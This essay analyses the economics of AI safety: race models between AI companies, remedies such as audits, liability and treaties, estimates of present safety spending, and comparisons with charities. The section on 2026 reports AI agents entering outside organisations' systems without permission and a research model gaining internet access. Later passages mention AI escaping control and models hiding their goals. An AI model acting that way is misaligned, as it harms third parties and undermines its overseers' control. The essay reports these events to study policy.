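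If a single rule set the pace for all three companies, each extra month of delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.25 percentage points. The companies would then take 69 months, and the risk would fall to 6%. The calculation leaves out harm to the public, so this pace would be best only for the companies as a group. If just one company adopted it, its two rivals would slow down only partly, and the risk would still be 57%.

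Gan set the strength of competition to make the companies race at the assumed speed, so the model can't show that real companies do race. The 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project. With an initial risk of 25%, competition explains 44% of the gap between racing and the common rule, compared with 65% in the main example (both figures average two methods of calculation). If the initial risk is below about 12%, the assumed speed isn't an equilibrium, however strong competition is. The median estimates in the surveys of AI researchers are below that, although they concern AI in general rather than a final stage at full speed.

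In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of a catastrophe has no effect on companies' choices, so a larger one does not make them more careful. If a rival will launch its AI anyway, and that AI would be just as deadly as a company's own, then the company that holds back gives up the prize without removing the danger. This reasoning depends entirely on the belief that the rival will launch.

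Players may also neglect safety when the disaster would hurt only them. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game with these expected payoffs, where an unsafe player loses everything if a disaster strikes.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player is safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Player is unsafe, no disaster | 121.6 | 68 |

In a laboratory game, unsafe development had the higher expected payoff against a safe rival unless the chance of disaster was above about 51%. Against an unsafe rival, the threshold was 92%. Participants who had fallen behind chose unsafe development more often. A game with invented payoffs can't show how a real company would behave, but it suggests that the firms in second or third place may need the closest supervision.

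Within a country, a government can stop such a race by setting minimum standards. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that this is much harder between countries, because no higher authority governs them. Officials who think falling behind a rival is unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

### Disasters that never happen

A programme that lowers extinction risk by 1 in 11,000 is good value for the United States at $30 billion a year. Voters would see the cost in the budget every year, but the programme would almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survived. Even if it did prevent extinction, voters would not see the disaster they had avoided.

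Leigh, a politician, argues that governments therefore prefer to respond to crises, where voters can see what they are doing. The outbreaks of SARS, Ebola and Zika were warnings before Covid, yet many rich countries lacked protective equipment and testing capacity in early 2020. Voters also have little reason to study such risks, since one vote almost never decides policy.

This is a plausible explanation, but Leigh gives no measurements of how voters treat prevention. Governments do pay for vaccines, dams and air-traffic control, which also succeed when nothing happens. People know what these measures prevent because they have seen diseases, floods and crashes, but nobody has seen a human extinction.

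### When self-interest is enough

Companies still have strong reasons to prevent a catastrophe that would kill everyone, including their own executives and researchers. Even if the owners of a company worth $1 trillion care only about themselves, they should pay up to $1 billion to lower the chance of losing everything by 0.1 percentage points.

Customers also pay for some kinds of safety. A bank won't trust an AI system that deletes its files or leaks its data, so a developer can earn money by fixing those faults. This works best for failures that happen often enough for customers to notice, but no customer can tell whether a model adds 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 to the risk of extinction.

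Self-interest can even stop a race if the danger is great enough. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, a disaster ends both firms' profits, but it can happen only if AI's capabilities run ahead of safety research. If the risk from running ahead is low, both firms race. If it is intermediate, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. If it is high, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium.

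The danger may have to be very high, though, before the firms would gain by holding back together. Suppose profits would grow by 20% a year if both firms raced and by 10% if both kept pace with safety research. If running ahead of that research carries a constant yearly risk of disaster, the firms are better off holding back together only when the risk is above 10%. At a 5% risk, firms that cared only about profit would prefer that both race, even though the public would have far more to lose from a disaster than they would.

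Regulation and reputation can make up some of the difference. A company that expects an accident to bring an investigation, lawsuits or lost contracts has a reason to prevent it, even if the victims are strangers. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company delaying a release for more tests may lose customers to less careful rivals. The report also finds little evidence on how well developers' voluntary safety measures work over the long term.

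### What happened in 2026

In 2026, AI agents run by leading developers entered outside organisations' computer systems without permission. OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw in widely* (2026). Those organisations had not agreed to be involved, so these incidents are clear examples of harm that developers impose on outsiders.

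The companies also delayed some of their own work to deal with the problem. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model gained limited internet access. Anthropic said in August that it had paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks. Reuters reported in September that, after internal safety tests, OpenAI had shelved a model planned for release in October.

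These decisions are hard to reconcile with the view that competition always overrides safety concerns. No law seems to have forced the companies to stop, and delay is expensive. But the pauses were short and came after the agents had misbehaved. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after tightening its security and blocking internet access. Earlier in the year, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found weaknesses in its internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

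The pauses are consistent with the idea that companies have an incentive to act when a failure is visible, traceable and embarrassing. That is encouraging for AI dangers that first cause failures of this kind. But the pauses are little evidence of whether a company would stop for a danger that appeared only in its own forecasts.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down together so that safety research and institutions could catch up. The heads of several rival companies supported him, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the American government to back an international effort, according to Fudenberg and Koh. We would expect this if companies wanted to slow down but feared doing so alone. Critics suspect that government intervention would mainly protect established companies and their profits. The appeal is weak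 evidence about executives' motives, because both sincere and self-serving executives could make it.

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. The same day, the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

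Officials met the companies again on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor and form an internal monitoring team by the end of December. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have a board committee review their compliance by then. These dates make it easier to notice when a company breaks its commitments, but the accord still includes no way to punish a company that does.

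Gan predicts that the accord will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from getting ahead. If the audits led every company to raise the share of computing power it spends on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's main example would fall from 75% to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4%. The model doesn't cover how well the audits would work.

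### What each remedy corrects

Because the causes differ, no single policy deals with all of them.

| Remedy | What it corrects | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on AI chips that funds research | Part of the harm to outsiders, and the shortage of research money | The prize for being first |
| Subsidies for safety research | Waiting to copy rivals' methods | The prize for being first |
| Liability | Harm that victims can trace and companies can afford | Extinction and very large disasters |
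| Mandatory audits | Hidden dangers and secret progress | Each company's freedom to race |
| A common limit on speed | Racing between companies in one country | Racing between countries |
| Treaties | Free riding and racing between countries | Secret cheating |

Jones asks whether governments should tax the chips that AI companies use and spend the revenue on safety research. If American companies bought $300 billion of AI chips a year, a 10% tax would raise $30 billion, or somewhat less if the tax led them to buy fewer chips. But a hospital that used AI to read X-rays would pay the same rate per chip as a company training a dangerous system. Companies might also move their data centres abroad. The tax would make development more expensive for every company, but each would still gain just as much by beating its rivals.

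Subsidies directly address the problem of copying, because the government pays for research that no company would fund alone. Their effect on racing is less clear. In Gan's main example, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if companies kept the same speed. But they would speed up, so the risk would fall only to 66%. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research makes mutual restraint easier, because firms that match its pace lose less growth.

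Liability requires less knowledge from officials, since courts can wait until harm occurs and then make the company responsible pay for it. That may be enough for small incidents, like those of 2026. To deter larger ones, a court could charge a company extra for a near miss that might easily have become a disaster the company could not afford. But the court would then have to estimate how likely the disaster had been.

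Mandatory audits could cover companies that refuse to sign a voluntary accord, and they could prevent one company from secretly moving ahead. But audits only tell regulators and rivals what a company is doing. To stop it, a government would need the power to block a dangerous system or set a common pace.

Companies that agree on a common pace may break competition law, which normally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output. Gan argues that regulators could distinguish agreements on safety standards or the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. Companies could also weaken the race by making it less painful to lose. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) examines a clause under which companies promise in advance to share extremely large profits. In the two-firm example, halving enmity this way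 would lower the chance of disaster from 50% to zero if the firms knew nothing about capabilities, but only from 67% to 42% if they knew everything.

Publishing every advance immediately would have a similar effect in Gan's model, because no company could get ahead. Real companies publish late and keep some work private, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

Treaties address problems that a single government can't solve, but they work only if each country can tell whether the others are complying. Leigh suggests that a medium-sized country such as Australia should specialise in one area, perhaps cyber security or testing AI systems, and share its expertise with others. That would let smaller countries contribute without paying for work in every area, though it wouldn't stop a race between great powers.

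### When governments choose badly

A market failure doesn't guarantee that a government will do better. Officials may fund well-connected laboratories, continue useless projects or write rules that suit the companies they know best. If two thirds of a $300 billion programme went to useless work, the other $100 billion would have to achieve the whole 1 in 11,000 reduction in risk for the programme to break even.

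Rules can also protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. If compliance costs $5 billion a year, a company worth $1 trillion can pay it, but a new rival with $10 billion can't. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, having fewer competitors usually makes the race safer, so losing some competition might be worth it. Customers would still pay higher prices, and the remaining companies would gain more influence over the government that regulates them.

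Politics could also lead to overspending on prevention. If voters reward action against visible dangers, a dramatic accident may lead governments to spend heavily and write rules aimed only at preventing a repeat. After the incidents of 2026, a government might spend too much on keeping AI agents off the internet and too little on dangers that nobody has yet seen.

Governments may also want to win the race themselves. If they value AI for its military power, they may subsidise faster development while also paying for safety. A larger safety programme would then offset only part of the danger their subsidies had created, and cutting those subsidies might reduce the risk and save taxpayers money.

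## What is spent now and what else the money could do

Nobody seems to publish a worldwide total for spending on AI safety. Any estimate has to combine donors' grants, government programmes and the little that AI companies disclose, and the total depends heavily on which work counts as safety.

The field was tiny until recently. Growiec and Prettner cite spending of $50 million in 2020, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that about 400 people were working to prevent an AI catastrophe in 2022. Both figures are now far out of date.

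### What donors and governments give

Donors are the easiest to count. *AI safety funder bulletin*, an online digest from mid-2026, lists the main ones.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy | $400 million | $1,000 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
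| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Smaller funders | about $30 million | about $50 million |
| Total, with some double counting | about $550 million | about $1,800 million |

Some of these numbers are guesses. The Longview figure for 2026 is double what the group moved in the first half of the year, and the OpenAI Foundation has announced only that it will give $1 billion across all its causes. The $35 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund seems to include its other causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts AI's share at 86% of about $34 million, or roughly $29 million, based on the 89 organisations the fund recommended for grants.

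More than 70% of the 2025 total came from Coefficient Giving, which gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The *AI safety funder bulletin* notes that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the large funders have supported the field for years, and that AI's new prominence has brought in few new donors.

Government money is harder to trace. *A genealogy of AI safety*, an online history of the field, finds that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union began to fund research. If that was still true in 2025, governments spent more than $550 million. But individual programmes can be small. The Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, has about £27 million (roughly $35 million) for some 60 projects, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft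 join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Part of that comes from companies, including $7.5 million from OpenAI, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. In October 2026 the chip maker Nvidia promised British safety researchers computing power worth $50 million a year for five years, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026).

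### What an AI company discloses

Anthropic reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety. This included work on alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). For research that AI agents carried out, the share was 12%. The company considers both figures conservative because it counted work that served safety and capability equally as capability work, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* points out that computing power is also an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on people.

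Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Six per cent of that is $0.36 billion, or about $0.7 billion a year, assuming that the week in July was typical and that safety got the same share of all this computing. This excludes salaries. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If a tenth of them worked on safety and each cost $500,000 a year, the total would be around $1 billion a year.

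Anthropic's draft prospectus for a stock-market listing doesn't disclose how much the company spends on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. In the prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that the returns on this research are unclear and that the research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled staff.

Computing power is probably scarcer than money at Anthropic, which had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June. Raising the safety share of research computing from 6% to 25% would cost about $2.3 billion a year at the rate of spending in early 2026. But the company says customers want more computing power than it has. In the first half of the year, it spent $2.4 billion on computing for customers and earned $16.3 billion in revenue from it, almost $7 for each dollar spent. If it diverted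 $2.3 billion of computing a year from customers to safety, it could lose around $15 billion a year in revenue, although it would presumably cut off the least profitable customers first. The full cost of a company's safety work, including lost revenue, can therefore be much higher than its safety budget.

### Which work counts

Suppose a company spends $1 billion on research. It spends $60 million purely on safety and $800 million purely on making its models more capable. The other $140 million goes to work that does both, such as training models to follow instructions reliably. Safety's share of the spending is 6% if only the pure safety work counts, and 20% if the work that does both is included.

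Westover and Sheffield (2026) face the same difficulty in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, where they try to define capability work rather than safety work. They want to limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, so they need a definition that a company can't escape by renaming its projects. When in doubt, they prefer to count harmless work as capability work. The simplest rule that meets their requirements would count everything an AI company does, but they want to leave room for safety research. They accept that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect measure.

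Any rule that rewards companies for a high safety share gives them a reason to relabel other work as safety, so outside checks matter. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will let independent evaluators working inside the company monitor these figures.

The motive for the work doesn't matter when judging whether too little is spent. If a company secures its models only to please its customers, and this also makes a catastrophe less likely, the money counts as mitigation. Work that stops a chatbot from giving rude answers may be worth the money but do nothing to reduce extinction risk. Anyone who counts such work in present spending should compare the total with a target that also includes it. Jones's 1% of GDP is a target for reducing extinction risk alone.

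### How large the gap is

The table compares a low and a high total for each of three definitions with 1% of American GDP, or about $310 billion. The low totals include only published spending and amounts that follow from Anthropic's figures, while the high totals are based partly on generous guesses.

| What counts | Low | High | 1% of US GDP is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk only | $0.55 billion | $1.9 billion | 160 to 560 |
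| All alignment and safety research | $1.3 billion | $9 billion | 34 to 240 |
| Also security, testing and product safety | $1.9 billion | $23 billion | 13 to 160 |

For existential risk, the low figure is what donors gave in 2025. The high figure is what they expect to give in 2026, plus the British fund and Nvidia's computing power. Neither includes work inside AI companies, because outsiders can't tell how much of it concerns extinction.

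The low figure for all safety research adds the cost of Anthropic's computing power. The high figure assumes that governments spend as much as donors and that Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI each spend $1 billion a year, like Anthropic.

The last row adds about $0.6 billion that investors put into AI safety companies in 2025, according to the broad count in New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* (2026), a commercial market report. The row's high figure also includes an assumed $2.7 billion more from each of the five developers for security, testing and product safety, which is 15% of a computing bill the size of Anthropic's.

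Spending is far below 1% of GDP by all of these counts. To reach that level, the five developers would each have to spend about $60 billion a year on safety, more than three times Anthropic's whole computing bill. The gap is even larger than this suggests, because these counts cover worldwide spending but the 1% is a share of one country's output. One per cent of world output would be more than $1 trillion.

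Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times count made after first-quarter earnings. Spending on reducing existential risk is between 0.08% and 0.26% of that, and the broadest count of safety spending is about 3%. These ratios don't show that safety spending is too low, because the amount needed may be a small share of total investment, just as a billion-dollar bridge may need only a million dollars of inspection.

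Delaying AI could in principle close the gap. If AI would add 1% to American output, a one-year delay would cost the country about $310 billion, as much as Jones's 1%. On the same assumption, a two-week halt by the whole industry would cost about $12 billion, and the pauses of 2026 were only partial.

New wealth could narrow the gap. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, cites an estimate that donors may soon have $370 billion for charity and could spend $37 billion to $100 billion of it a year across all causes. If a tenth of that spending went to AI safety, it would add about $4 billion to $10 billion a year. Even the whole $100 billion would be only a third of 1% of American GDP.

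The mildest claim of underinvestment comes from Shulman and Thornley, whose package for the United States allowed up to $1 billion a year for AI safety and governance. Donors expect to give nearly twice that in 2026. Shulman and Thornley proposed government spending, and the larger total from donors doesn't prove that the next dollar would be wasted. But anyone who wants another billion must now argue that the field can use a third billion well, which is harder than arguing for the first.

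### Why projects can't be judged one at a time

AI is one of several dangers that a society could pay to reduce. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that a government can go wrong by applying a cost-benefit test to each danger separately, even if it gets every test right.

In their simplest example, two disasters will certainly happen at a known future date unless people prevent them. Each would halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and at that date. Risk aversion θ is 2, so the utility of consumption c is −1/c, and for simplicity nobody discounts the future. In the table, consumption today is $100, which counts as 1 in the welfare calculations.

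| Disasters prevented | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $100 | $25 | −5.00 |
| One | $65 | $32.50 | −4.62 |
| Both | $42.25 | $42.25 | −4.73 |

People would give up 40% of their consumption to prevent either one of two disasters, and 60% to prevent both. Each project costs 35%, so either is worth doing on its own. But once people have given up 40%, the second project is worth only another 20 points, or 33% of the remaining 60. That is less than the 35% it costs, so they should prevent one disaster and accept the other.

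The first sacrifice makes the second more painful, and preventing one disaster leaves people with less to gain from preventing the other. If only one disaster threatened, they would give up 33% to prevent it instead of 40%.

Martin and Pindyck also show that dealing with the most serious danger first and then considering the others can fail. In another of their examples, preventing the first of three disasters is worth far more than it costs, and preventing each of the other two is worth a little more than it costs. A government that could prevent only one should choose the first, but the best plan is to prevent the other two and not the first.

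Martin and Pindyck then apply their method to seven real dangers (a mega-virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes), but not to AI. Which of the seven to prevent depends in a complicated way on risk aversion and patience, according to Mapping Ignorance's *Which catastrophes should be averted?*.

The result matters more for the boldest claims about AI than for modest ones. If θ is 2 and people give up 1% of their consumption, each remaining dollar becomes about 2% more valuable, which would rarely change a decision about another project. If they give up 15.8%, as in Jones's baseline, each remaining dollar becomes about 41% more valuable. But many small projects together can have the same effect as one large one, so a government can't approve an unlimited number of safety programmes at 1% of GDP each.

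Extinction also differs from the disasters in these examples because it ends everything that other projects protect. Suppose two independent dangers each have a 10% chance of killing everyone. The chance of surviving both is 81%. Removing one danger raises it to 90%, a gain of nine points, and removing the other then raises it to 100%, a gain of ten. Protection against one extinction risk makes protection against another slightly more valuable, which partly offsets the growing burden of paying for protection. Some projects also reduce two dangers at once. Martin and Pindyck mention that work against nuclear terrorism might help prevent bioterrorism.

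### Lives for $5,000

GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates that some of those it recommends can save a life for about $5,000, for example by preventing malaria. An American agency that values a life at $10 million is willing to pay 2,000 times as much to save one. Critics of spending on AI risk argue that it buys an uncertain reduction in a speculative danger, when the same money could save far more people with near certainty.

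| Programme | Lives counted | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion that lowers extinction risk by 1 in 11,000 | Americans | $10 million |
| The same | Everyone now alive | $415,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley's package, 0.1 points less risk | Everyone now alive | $80,000 |
| The same, 0.5 points less risk | Everyone now alive | $16,000 |
| Charities that GiveWell recommends | People they help | $5,000 |

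If only living people count, the charities save more lives for the money in every comparison in the table, even though the better result for Shulman and Thornley's package is optimistic and comes mostly from biological defences. Their $10 billion allowance for AI would match the charities if it saved 2 million lives on average, which would require lowering extinction risk by about 0.024 percentage points, or 1 in 4,100. Under Jones's baseline, this much money achieves about a two-hundredth of that reduction. Counting years of life instead of lives would favour the charities even more, because many of the people they save are small children. Counting future generations could easily reverse the ranking.

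The VSL test checks whether the people who pay for a safety measure would rather have the safety or the money, and is meant for a government that taxes its citizens to protect them. The cheapest-life test is for someone with a fixed sum who wants to save as many people as possible, wherever they live. By that second test, the United States should stop improving its roads and buy mosquito nets for Africa instead. Few governments accept that conclusion, so failing the test doesn't make AI safety worse than most of what they already fund.

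A project can pass the VSL test and still be a poor choice for a donor, because cheap ways of saving lives also pass it, and by a wide margin. If the VSL is proportional to income and is $7 million for an average American, it is about $140,000 for someone with a fiftieth of that income. Saving that person's life for $5,000 is worth 28 times what it costs. Societies can therefore be spending far too little on both malaria and AI risk.

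The right comparison depends on where the money would come from. A foundation that moves a grant from malaria to AI safety gives up the chance to save lives at $5,000 each, so it needs to believe either that its AI grant is unusually effective or that future people count. A government that raises the money by taxing AI chips mostly gives up the chips that companies would otherwise have bought.

The cheapest opportunities would also run out. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, according to the World Health Organization. If charities could prevent all those deaths at $5,000 each, doing so would cost $3 billion a year, about a hundredth of Jones's 1% of GDP. The comparison with charities is therefore a serious argument against spending the next billion dollars on AI safety, but it provides little guidance on how to spend the rest of the $300 billion.

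### Harms that people can measure

AI also contributes to harms for which there are records, such as fraud, cybercrime and lost jobs. Suppose AI-enabled fraud costs Americans $20 billion a year, and spending $1 billion on prevention would cut it by a tenth. That would save $2 billion, twice the programme's cost. If each American life is valued at $10 million, spending $1 billion on extinction risk would have to lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 1.7 million to provide the same benefit.

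That is a tiny reduction, but nobody could check whether it had happened. A government would have figures on the fraud programme within a few years and could end it if losses didn't fall. This is a good reason to prefer the fraud programme when the two estimates are close, but a weaker one when the estimated benefit of work on extinction is a hundred times larger, because a cautious official could divide that estimate by ten and still prefer the work on extinction.

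AI companies already put some money into more immediate problems. Anthropic has committed $200 million to working with governments to study how AI changes the economy and society, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety* pledges $2 million. A broad count of safety spending might include both, but neither is likely to affect the chance of extinction.

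The same money protects against both kinds of harm when they share a cause. Criminals who steal a powerful model can use it for fraud, and terrorists who steal it might use it to design a virus, so securing the model reduces both dangers. Better defences against intrusions like those by AI agents in 2026 would also stop ordinary hackers, and might hinder an AI trying to escape its makers' control.

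A project is much easier to justify if it does more than reduce extinction risk. Suppose $1 billion of computer security prevents $0.8 billion of crime. To justify the remaining $0.2 billion, it has to lower extinction risk by only 1 in 17 million, whereas a $1 billion project with no other benefit would have to lower it by 1 in 3.4 million. If the security prevented more than $1 billion of crime, it would be worth funding even if AI could never kill everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies of this kind.

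Measures to address job losses overlap less with measures to reduce extinction risk. Retraining workers or paying them while they look for new jobs doesn't make AI safer. Slowing AI down would give both workers and safety researchers more time, but it would also delay the benefits for everyone else.

If the danger is an AI takeover, a government that funded only projects with measurable benefits would miss some of the most important work. Research into whether an advanced model is hiding its goals, for example, may not prevent any fraud or save any jobs, so the reduction in extinction risk alone has to justify its cost.
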